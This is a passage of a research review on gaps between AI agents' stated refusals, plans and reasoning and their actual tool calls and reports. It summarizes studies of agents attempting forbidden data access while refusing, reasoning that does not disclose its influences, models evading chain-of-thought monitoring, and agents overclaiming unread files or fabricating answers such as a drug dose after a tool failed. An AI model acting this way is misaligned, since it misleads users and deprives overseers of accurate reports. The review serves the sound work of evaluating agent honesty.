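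With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). With the safety prompt, the share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek, and 219 GAP cases remained across the six models.

The refusals counted here appear in the agent's final message, after all the tool calls, so they don't show an agent saying no and then acting anyway. An agent may have fetched the records, seen what they contained and declined to pass them on. The tool-encouraging prompt instructed agents to work in roughly that order. In four of the six domains, including law, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden, and legal scenarios supplied 108 of the 219 cases that remained with the safety prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge the problem of order but argue that the call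 is itself the violation, because a real query would reach the database whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

They are right about the harm, but whether the refusal misled the user depends on its wording. The scoring counts both "I won't share these records" and "I can't access these records" as refusals, although only the first can be true once a forbidden query has succeeded.

Some GAP cases may not be real contradictions, because in a third of the runs the monitoring software blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial. An agent that tried a call, received the denial and wrote "I cannot access that" would count as a GAP case, although its message was accurate. The published rates imply about 1,000 GAP cases across the three prompts, but the researchers' breakdown of the runs without blocking contains only 511. About half of the cases therefore seem to have come from the third of runs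 with blocking. Rates for the unblocked runs alone would better measure how often agents' words contradicted their actions. Blocking had no detectable effect on how often agents attempted forbidden calls, although the test could have missed a difference smaller than about 10 percentage points.

Cartagena and Teixeira also define an exploratory signal called Risk-Acknowledged Departure. It applies when an agent's written reasoning matches one of ten patterns of language about risk and the agent still attempts a forbidden call. They could compute it only for Claude and DeepSeek, which exposed their reasoning, and they give no overall rate because the patterns miss many cases.

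In one of the missed cases, a user told Claude to act as an "evil confidant" who ignores security rules. In its reasoning, Claude identified this as an attempt at manipulation and resolved not to play along. It then argued that the tools' own access controls would decide what the user was allowed to see, and requested four passwords and keys for live systems. A broader keyword search put 222 of 254 forbidden-call runs by Claude in a similar category, but nobody checked the search against human judgments. A warning in the reasoning therefore doesn't reliably stop the call, though these cases don't settle whether the reasoning produced it.

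Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided the problem of order by giving five open-weight models the same harmful requests in separate conversations, with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in a plain chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call in the matching conversation with tools. The wording also differed, because the prompts in the conversations with tools named specific tools. The results are good evidence that a chat test poorly predicts what an agent will do, but no agent in the study contradicted itself within a session, and no user received a false refusal.

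### Justified replanning and misleading departures

An agent might plan to back up a database and then change its structure. If it finds that the database is empty, it can reasonably skip the backup. If it skips the backup because time is short and tells no one, the log may show the same missing step, but the user will still believe that a backup exists.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, offers a mathematical account of when an agent should change its plan. After something goes wrong, the agent can repair the plan, write a new one or give up. Their values are:

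- Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ δ_R(d) n
- Replan: V − c_P − σ δ_P n
- Give up: W

V is the value of the best plan now available, and d is the share of the old plan that the problem affects. Δ is how far a repaired plan falls short of the best one, and the two c terms are the effort of working out the repair or the new plan. The last term in the first two lines is the burden on other people and agents who were relying on the old plan. It is the product of the number of steps (n), the amount of change per step (δ) and the burden of each change (σ). W is the value of the alternative to continuing, such as handing the task to a person.

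Under fairly mild assumptions, the agent should repair the plan when the damage is small and make a new plan when it is large, unless giving up is worth more than either. The damage is greater when the steps depend on each other. If each step in a six-step plan relies on the one before, a single broken step forces the agent to recheck 3.5 steps on average, compared with one if the steps are independent. A sensible response to one failed call can therefore look like a complete departure from the plan.

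The model also distinguishes between departures from a plan that matter to other people and those that don't. As the effort of writing a new plan approaches zero, the only reason left to keep an old one is that others depend on it. Nobody depends on the plan in a household simulation, but a user who has approved a plan and gone home does, and can't object to a change without hearing about it. Tewari does not model disclosure, but it would presumably make a change less disruptive by letting people adjust.

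*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports of failed delegation, classed 763 reports (11.5%) as cases where the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. Only 35 concerned agents that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. People may be quicker to notice and report a broken agreement than an agent that is too rigid, so these counts don't show which failure is more common.

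An evaluator can often separate the two kinds of departure by reading the transcript. The tool results show whether the agent learned anything relevant between stating the plan and departing from it, and its messages show whether it announced the change. Oota and colleagues use this approach in a second measure, in which a model judge scores how much of the plan the agent completed. If the agent explicitly revised the plan, the judge compares its later actions with the revised version.

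A mismatch between what an agent says it will do and the calls it makes is not enough to show deception. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a standard philosophical view is that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to form a false belief. Some researchers use definitions that leave out intent, but even these usually require more than a mismatch. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behavior in agents, counts a changed plan as deception only if the agent also gives the user a materially misleading account.

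SPADE-Bench (Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated tools to compare agents' plans with their actions in ordinary and pressured versions of tasks. Agents will sometimes depart from their plans even in the ordinary version, so comparing the two versions can show whether pressure makes departures more frequent. It can't show by itself that the additional departures are deceptive, because pressure can also be a good reason to change a plan.

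*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes several kinds of pressure on agents, including deadlines, tight budgets, tools that keep failing and users who stress the urgency of a task. A tool that fails five times puts pressure on the agent, but it is also evidence that the plan won't work. In some of the paper's scenarios, no course of action satisfies both the user's request and the safety rules, and the right response is to refuse and explain why. An agent that had planned to finish the task would have to depart from its plan to refuse.

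A divergence score therefore doesn't justify the word "deception", however large the gap between the two versions. The case would be stronger if the agent stated its plan after it knew about the pressure, learned nothing new before departing from it, and left the user believing it had followed the plan. Researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that the plan had stopped influencing the model, as in the coding runs where reminders helped.

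*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents in repeated games planned to break their word. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. The researchers classed a broken announcement as premeditated if the agent had already written in its plan that it would announce one move and make another.

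In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time, and in more than 96% of those cases it had already written the different move in its private plan. In another game, where one player had to make a sacrifice or everyone would lose, only 4.5% of its broken announcements were premeditated. The agents saw everyone's announcements before making their final moves, so many of the remaining cases could be reasonable responses to new information. A test that recorded only announcements and actions would have counted the premeditated and unpremeditated cases as the same failure.

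Agents sometimes planned to act against their announcements in ways that helped the others. In the restaurant game, agents running Llama 4 Maverick usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Shi and colleagues point out that the model also generates the private plan, which may not reflect what determined the move.

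## Whether the written reasoning produces the action

A reader might want to know three different things about an agent's written reasoning. Take the earlier example of an agent that raises a time limit, supposedly because a test is slow:

- Agreement: does the action match what the reasoning says? The agent wrote that it would raise the limit, and the log shows the edit.
- Dependence: would changing the reasoning change the action? A researcher could replace the sentence about the slow test with one concluding that the limit is fine, then see whether the agent still makes the edit.
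- Disclosure: does the reasoning mention what moved the model? If the agent made the edit because of a suggested answer in another file, removing that answer should prevent the edit, and faithful reasoning would mention it.

Comparing an agent's written reasoning with its action log shows only whether the two agree. Researchers test whether the action depends on the reasoning by changing the reasoning and running the model again. They test whether the model discloses a suspected influence by changing that influence and then reading what the model wrote.

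Reasoning can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the suggested answer might bias the agent's reasoning toward a higher limit, and the reasoning might then determine the edit. The action would depend on the reasoning, but a reader of that reasoning would not learn about the suggestion. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the reasoning rather than directly. This criterion excludes reasoning that the model ignores, but reasoning can meet it without mentioning everything that shaped it.

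### Hints, shortened reasoning and planted mistakes

The usual test of disclosure puts a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the suggested answer, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) both used this kind of test and found that models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it, according to a summary in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). The 2025 paper tested newer models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and these acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports.

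In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They had a 175-billion-parameter model reason about questions from eight multiple-choice tests. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

One question stated that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the correct figure, so in this case the mistake in the reasoning changed the answer.

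The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. This may be because the model could already answer most of the science questions without reasoning. It got 96% of the easiest set right either way. On a set of logic questions, reasoning had the second-largest influence on the answers of any test but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

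Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come simply from having more text to process before answering. Larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, which suggests that models rely on it less as they become able to answer without it.

### Influences that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, tested whether the hint's location matters. They gave 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also contained signs of the user's views, either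 in the user's message or in a tool result. Some versions stated the view in a summary, and others left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history.

For answers that matched the user's view, the researchers measured how often the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the same text came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's view.

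Some of these matches could be coincidences. Each issue had two sides and the researchers tested both, so a model that ignored the user's view and always took the same side would match it half the time. Across the models, between 43% and 58% of answers matched, depending on how the view appeared. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took neither side when the prompt gave no sign of the user's view. This makes coincidences less likely but doesn't rule them out, because almost any addition to a prompt can move a model toward one side. If models ignored tool results more often than user messages, coincidences could account for part of the difference between the two.

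Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a tool result had no influence just because an agent's reasoning does not mention it. Asking the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the difference between how open the reasoning was about tool results and about user messages in seven models, and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because the reasoning became less open about views in the user's message.

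Disclosure does not necessarily improve as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI adds that its concerns about evasion rest largely on tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring.

### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

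Other experiments examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers use a simple formula called a linear probe to predict from these numbers what the model will do. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers choose the weights using examples where they know what the model went on to do, then test the probe on new examples.

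*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. It tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Some requests came with a suitable tool, while for others the right response was to answer directly, ask for more information or explain that the model couldn't help.

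The probes predicted tool calls well from activations just before the first reasoning token. Their AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random case that ended in a tool call higher than a random case that did not, so guessing would give 0.5.

A successful probe does not show that the model has made a decision. If a user asks for music and the only tool sets the volume, the prompt makes the right response fairly obvious, and the probe may be detecting that. The early predictions matched predictions from the end of the reasoning only a little over 80% of the time. The reasoning may have changed the outcome in some of the remaining cases, and the probe may have been wrong in others.

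To find out whether the activations influence the choice, the researchers used steering, which means changing activations while the model runs. They averaged the activations from cases that ended in a tool call, subtracted the average from cases that didn't, and added a multiple of the difference:

h′ = h + α(μ_call − μ_no call)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, the two μ terms are the averages, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model toward a call, and a negative α pushes it away.

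In one example, a user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. The probe's estimated probability of a tool call was 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it could not play audio, and it told the user so. With steering, it noted the same mismatch but then wrote that the user might have wanted the volume tool, concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and made that call.

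The table shows the percentage of choices that flipped at the strongest setting. Each figure is based on 100 cases. Results with reasoning switched off are in parentheses and are available only for Qwen3-4B.

| Model and test set | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 (18) | 62 (29) |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 (20) | 53 (27) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

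The abstract gives a range of 7–79%, but the lowest figure for reasoning models at the strongest setting is 11%. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task caused no flips, so disturbing the model in general did not produce the effect.

Two language models then compared the steered and unsteered reasoning. They gave the same classification to 161 of the induced tool calls. In 156 of these, the steered reasoning either included made-up support for the call, such as a default value or an intention the user had not expressed, or acknowledged a problem and dismissed it. When steering prevented a call, the reasoning more often contained hesitation or a change of direction.

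Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalizes a decision that steering has already changed. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't show that the decision changed first, because the researchers steered the model throughout, including while it wrote its reasoning. In the volume example, steering may have produced the strange argument, which may then have produced the tool call. The poor quality of the reasoning doesn't show which came first, because when no tool fits the request, a model can only reason its way to a call by inventing something or overlooking the problem.

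Switching reasoning off suggests that it did contribute to Qwen3-4B's choices. The same push flipped 18–29% of them without reasoning and 26–62% with it. If the reasoning were only commentary on a decision already made, removing it should not have weakened the push. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two modes may differ in other ways.

Gong, Han and colleagues studied tool calls made without written reasoning in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026). They found that changing one verb in a coding request, for example from "write" to "discuss", could make Qwen3-8B answer in text instead of calling a tool. They took 500 prompt pairs where this happened and averaged the difference in activations between the two versions. Adding the resulting vector at one layer induced a call in every held-out "discuss"-type prompt, and subtracting it prevented a call in every "write"-type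 prompt.

The vector had a weaker effect in long customer-service sessions with many tools and earlier calls. Subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls, and adding it caused a call in 70.0% of turns that would otherwise have been text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of choices.

Gong and colleagues also traced the tendency to call a tool to the part of the prompt that specifies the format of a tool call. That part alone made a call almost certain, whatever verb the user's request contained. With the full prompt, requests to discuss or explore something suppressed the tendency. An agent explaining a tool call would probably cite the user's request rather than the formatting instructions, although the study did not test this. The model ran without reasoning, so the study shows that a model can choose to call a tool without writing reasons first. Whether reasoning affects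 that choice when the model does write some remains open.

### Transplanted and swapped reasoning

A more direct way to test whether the action depends on the reasoning is to give the model reasoning from a different situation. Okcu, Wang and colleagues ran this test on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model had to cross a grid, collect a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned about it and moved in one of four directions.

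To track how the choice developed, the researchers first stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced the model to pick a direction. Before any reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 expected from a guess. Its preferred move then changed six times on average. It settled at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning.

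An agent can state its choice well after the choice has formed. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning contained a clear written conclusion, the model's preferred move had almost always settled before that conclusion, by a median of 523 tokens. The model's confidence in the move often kept rising after it settled, so the later reasoning was not necessarily useless.

For the transplants, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move. They cut off the transplanted reasoning early, halfway or late (about 90% of the way through), and again forced the model to choose a move. With the late cut, the move followed the transplanted reasoning in 68.9% of these mismatched pairs. In control pairs, where the prompt and the reasoning pointed to the same move, it did so in 98.5%. So the prompt still had some influence, but the reasoning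 usually had more.

By the late cut, the reasoning has often named a move, so the model may just be repeating it. The early cut should help rule this out, because in most cases the reasoning had not yet proposed a move. Even at the early cut, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of about 0.6. That is surprisingly high, since the eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning in ordinary runs. The transplant experiment may have included easier decisions, so the late result is safer to rely on.

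An unsupported claim could also change the model's preference. The researchers added a sentence saying that, after another look at the grid, the model's second choice was correct. This sentence always changed the model's preference when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. The added claim contained no information about the grid, so an action can depend on reasoning that doesn't justify it.

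Changing activations had much less effect than changing text. Pushing the activations toward a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Even replacing all the activations for up to the last 12 reasoning tokens redirected the move in at most 20.8% of cases. A probe could predict how decided the model was from these same activations, so researchers can't always use the information they read from a model to control it.

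*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) swapped reasoning between two nearly identical situations, which makes the result easier to interpret. The agents had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. From time to time, an agent learned from a message that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work that out from the history.

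In this task, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it did not reason, and in 1.4–2.3% when it did. The content of the reasoning mattered too. On a set of saved prompts, the model's own reasoning cut violations from 49% to 6% of attempts, while the same number of dots in its place had little effect. A correct table of which files were locked reduced violations only to 32%, so the reasoning must have done more than recover those facts.

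For the swap, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and generated reasoning for each history. Neither model moved the locked file when given the reasoning generated for the locked history. When the researchers substituted the reasoning from the unlocked history, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104.

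Those counts are higher than they may look, because even when the file really was unlocked, the same reasoning led to a move in only 45 and 41 pairs. The agent often issued some other command first. When the researchers held the reasoning constant, changing the history affected the decision to move the file in at most two pairs. Changing only the sentences in the reasoning that stated whether the file was locked affected the decision in one pair, so the agents seem to have followed the reasoning's conclusion or plan rather than that single fact.

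Swapping the reasoning also changed what Qwen3-8B did when the lock had changed during the session. It moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the other version's reasoning and in 4 with reasoning from the same version. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the file in 12 of 303 pairs with the other version's reasoning and in 7 with reasoning from the same version, because the reasoning from both versions rarely led it to move the file. Its reasoning still affected its actions, since it moved the locked file 98 times without any.

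Not every system's actions depend on its written reasoning. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a similar test on DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes reasoning before controlling a robot. Its training included a stage meant to make its actions depend more on its reasoning. When the researchers reversed the statement about whether the gripper should close on an object, the robot's approach changed by only 0.1 millimeters on average. The gripper command changed in 18.8% of the edited segments. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish had a larger effect on both measures.

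### How an early decision and influential reasoning can coexist

A probe can predict a tool call before the reasoning starts, and different reasoning can still change what an agent does. Both can be true because a prompt can make an action predictable by making the reasoning predictable. When a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, Qwen3-4B will probably reason that it can't play audio and then reply that it can't. A probe could predict that reply from the start even if the reply depended entirely on the reasoning.

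A model can also have a strong early preference that its reasoning can override. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found both the preference and the ability to override it in the same models. They gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no questions, including whether a statement about history contained an anachronism. On those questions, probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before any reasoning, with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for every model.

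The researchers then took questions that the models had answered correctly and changed the reasoning in two ways. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the answers mostly didn't depend on it. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers to the anachronism questions. Cox and colleagues point out that whether an answer forms before the reasoning is a separate question from whether the reasoning can still overturn it.

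The early preference was weaker when the task required more work. On logic questions, the probes' AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88, and reasoning raised the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65% to 90%. In the grid task, where the agent had to plan a route around walls, the eventual move was hard to predict from the prompt alone. Earlier research summarized in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* likewise found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

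The best explanation is that a model starts with a weak or strong preference, which its reasoning can strengthen, weaken or replace. The grid task results fit this explanation, because the added sentence had less effect the more confident the model was, but rarely had no effect. Reasoning before a routine tool call may therefore have little effect on the action, while reasoning in which the agent works out a file's current state may largely determine what it does next.

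However, swaps and transplants show only that reasoning can change an agent's action, not how often it does so in ordinary use. A model's own reasoning will usually support its early preference, so it may seldom override that preference. These experiments also do not show whether the reasoning includes everything that influenced it. An agent could follow its reasoning at every step while a suggestion in a tool result, which the reasoning never mentions, determines the conclusion.

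### Small models and hidden reasoning

The models in the probing, steering and swapping experiments had between 1.5 and 24 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models. Most of the experiments examined a single choice at a time, such as one tool call, one move on a grid or one file command. In a long session, each choice affects what the agent reads next, and its earlier reasoning may remain in its input.

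Mouseli and Moayedi examined cases in which an agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked and a message then announced that its lock had changed. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases if its earlier notes were still in the prompt, and in 10 if they were not. An action can therefore depend on written reasoning that was once accurate but is now out of date.

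Researchers outside the companies generally can't repeat these experiments on commercial agents. Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, and swapping requires access to its full reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI provide at most a summary of that reasoning. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the full reasoning may have omitted it or the summary may have left it out. Some of the computation may also leave less readable traces. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that makes its internal traces less legible than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

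Outside researchers can still change the prompt and run the agent again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this approach in *Would this change your answer?*. Their system finds an unexpected response, proposes possible causes, edits the prompt to test each one and samples 30 new responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

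In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because it was told to respond with the call and "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

An investigation costs about $1–2, which makes the method practical for individual incidents. It can identify which parts of a prompt affect an action, regardless of the reasons the agent writes down. Karvonen and colleagues caution that many of its explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and they treat only the measured effects of the edits as established. They ran their main experiments without written reasoning. When they applied the method to reasoning models, they found many responses whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. These included cases of unfaithful reasoning where nobody had planted a hint.

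## Reports of work that was not done

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. The researchers first noticed the claims in conversations between people and the model, then used another language model to question o3 and collect more examples. When someone asked o3 how it had run the code, it often defended the claim. In one case, it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

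Anyone who knew which tools o3 had could tell these claims were false. Newer agents usually have the tools they mention, so researchers have to check such claims against logs, as Smyth and colleagues did for 1,140 runs by twelve models.

### File reviews that agents could have finished

Unlike many tests of false reporting, Smyth and colleagues' OverclaimBench uses tasks that an agent can complete. In each of its five scenarios, the agent reviews a folder of files with planted defects, writes a one-page brief and describes how it scoped the review.

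| Scenario | Files | What the agent has to decide | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | 100 | The main risks in a billing service | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | What to fix first in a cloud configuration | 1 |
| Release check | 221 | Whether a payments service is ready to ship | 4 |
| Proof review | 240 | Whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 3 |
| Sprint planning | 519 | Which backlog items a software team must do next | 3 |

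Eight proprietary models ran in their companies' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios. Each scenario's files fit within every proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so these models did not have to skip files for lack of space.

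To measure what an agent read, a program lists the lines that appear in only one of the scenario's files. A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears in a tool result. A search that returns one such line is enough, but a result that shows only the file's name does not count. Reads by subagents, which are additional agents that the main agent can assign work to, also count.

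This test is very lenient because a run counts as complete if it touched every file. In one proof review, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs. It had touched every file, but only 57% of the lines had reached the model. Among all the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the reports from incomplete reviews. It saw the agent's final message, any saved report and a list of the files that the agent had and had not touched. It only had to decide whether the report explicitly claimed a full review (an overclaim), left the gap undisclosed or admitted it. It did not have to work out what had happened from a log, which caused many errors in the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. The judge classified each report eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. This figure measures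 consistency, not accuracy. Most of the disagreements were between overclaims and undisclosed gaps, both of which mislead the reader.

In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% overclaimed, 27.5% left the gap undisclosed and 19.6% admitted it. The table gives percentages for each model:

| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete: admitted | Incomplete: undisclosed | Incomplete: overclaimed |
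|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 17 | 19 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 41 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 25 | 2 | 74 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 24 | 66 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 4 | 40 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 10 | 56 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 5 | 37 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 35 | 13 | 52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 33 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 15 | 22 | 63 |
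| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 18 | 9 | 74 |

Some of the overclaims were large. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 files in full, but it had received text from only one. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample". It had never opened 46 of them, including the one with the only defect it missed.

A report can also omit unfinished work without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" in the release check. This was true, but compiling a file does not show its text to the model, and the agent had left 85 files unopened. Final reports always leave out most of what an agent did, as the omission rates in real coding sessions show, but here the user had specifically asked about the scope of the review.

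Only 10% of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews contained an explicit false claim, the lowest rate of any model. A test that counted only these claims, and not undisclosed gaps, would have ranked Grok as the most honest, even though its incomplete reviews misled the reader more often than those of Opus 5.

An agent that has not read everything can still report honestly by telling the user what is left to check. In another proof review, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and checked only the headers of the rest. It called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

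### Missed defects and delegated reviews

Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Most of the difference probably comes from what the agents read. Reports mentioned a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had reached the model, and 1.8% of the time when any of those lines were missing.

Agents that admitted a gap missed an even larger share of defects, 76.8%, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were harder to find. An overclaim therefore does not mean the review was worse than one with an admitted gap. It does harm because it leaves the user with no reason to look at the remaining files.

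Smyth and colleagues then tested whether delegation would help. Six Claude and GPT models repeated the scenarios with an instruction either to use subagents or to avoid them, for 600 runs each way:

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

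The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. This is right for the reviews that remained incomplete, but subagents left fewer reviews incomplete, which reduced the share of all runs that ended in a misleading report from 46% to 31%.

Delegation also complicates the definition of an overclaim, which requires evidence in the agent's own context that contradicts its report. The main agent may see only what a subagent sends back. If the subagent skips some files and says it read them, the main agent can repeat the false claim without having seen evidence against it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. Some of the misleading reports in the delegation experiment may have started this way.

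The overall rates do not apply to agent work in general. The researchers used large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus models, which could have made Claude models look worse than the others. Even so, Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports among its incomplete reviews.

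### When a tool fails

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, made it impossible for agents to do what the user asked. They gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with a broken tool, a missing tool or a file that did not contain the necessary information. An honest agent could still succeed in one sense, by telling the user what had gone wrong. The table shows how often the agents failed to do so, averaged across the models:

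| Obstacle | Failure not reported |
|---|---|
| The tools for reading files were broken | 63% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76% |
| The requested file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | 54% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a file | 72% |
| The requested file did not exist online | 61% |

The figure in the third row counts only agents that answered from the similar file without saying so. In the two download tasks, agents passed off a file they had written as the download in 22% of cases when they had no download tool and in 45% when the file did not exist. The researchers counted a file as honest if anything in it or in the agent's reply hinted that it was synthetic.

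Guo and colleagues call this "upward deception", after employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Their definition is weaker than the name suggests, because it only requires the report to imply more success than the log shows. In some cases, however, the log shows that the agent had evidence of its failure. One agent searched for the dose of a drug, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

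The wording of the request accounts for part of the problem. Many of the tasks with broken tools or uninformative files required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves little room to explain a failure. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models, the rate of unreported failures fell by 23 to 40 percentage points, but remained at 48–73%. In the download tasks, removing the second task that depended on the file reduced the rate by 3 to 20 points.

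A more recent experiment suggests that agents report failures much more reliably when a tool clearly signals them. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for single facts held in fictional company systems, such as an account balance. The model had to call a tool, which never returned a usable value. Sometimes the tool returned an error status, and sometimes it returned the status "ok" with a value that was missing, out of date, garbled or redacted.

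A response counted as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's result could not support or invented a reason for withholding the value, such as a privacy policy. When the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was instructed to base its answers on the tool's result, none of its responses to an error status were dishonest. When the status was "ok", the rate of dishonest responses ranged from 3.5% for results that were cut off to 45.3% for redacted values. Three other models also gave more unsupported values with this instruction than without it.

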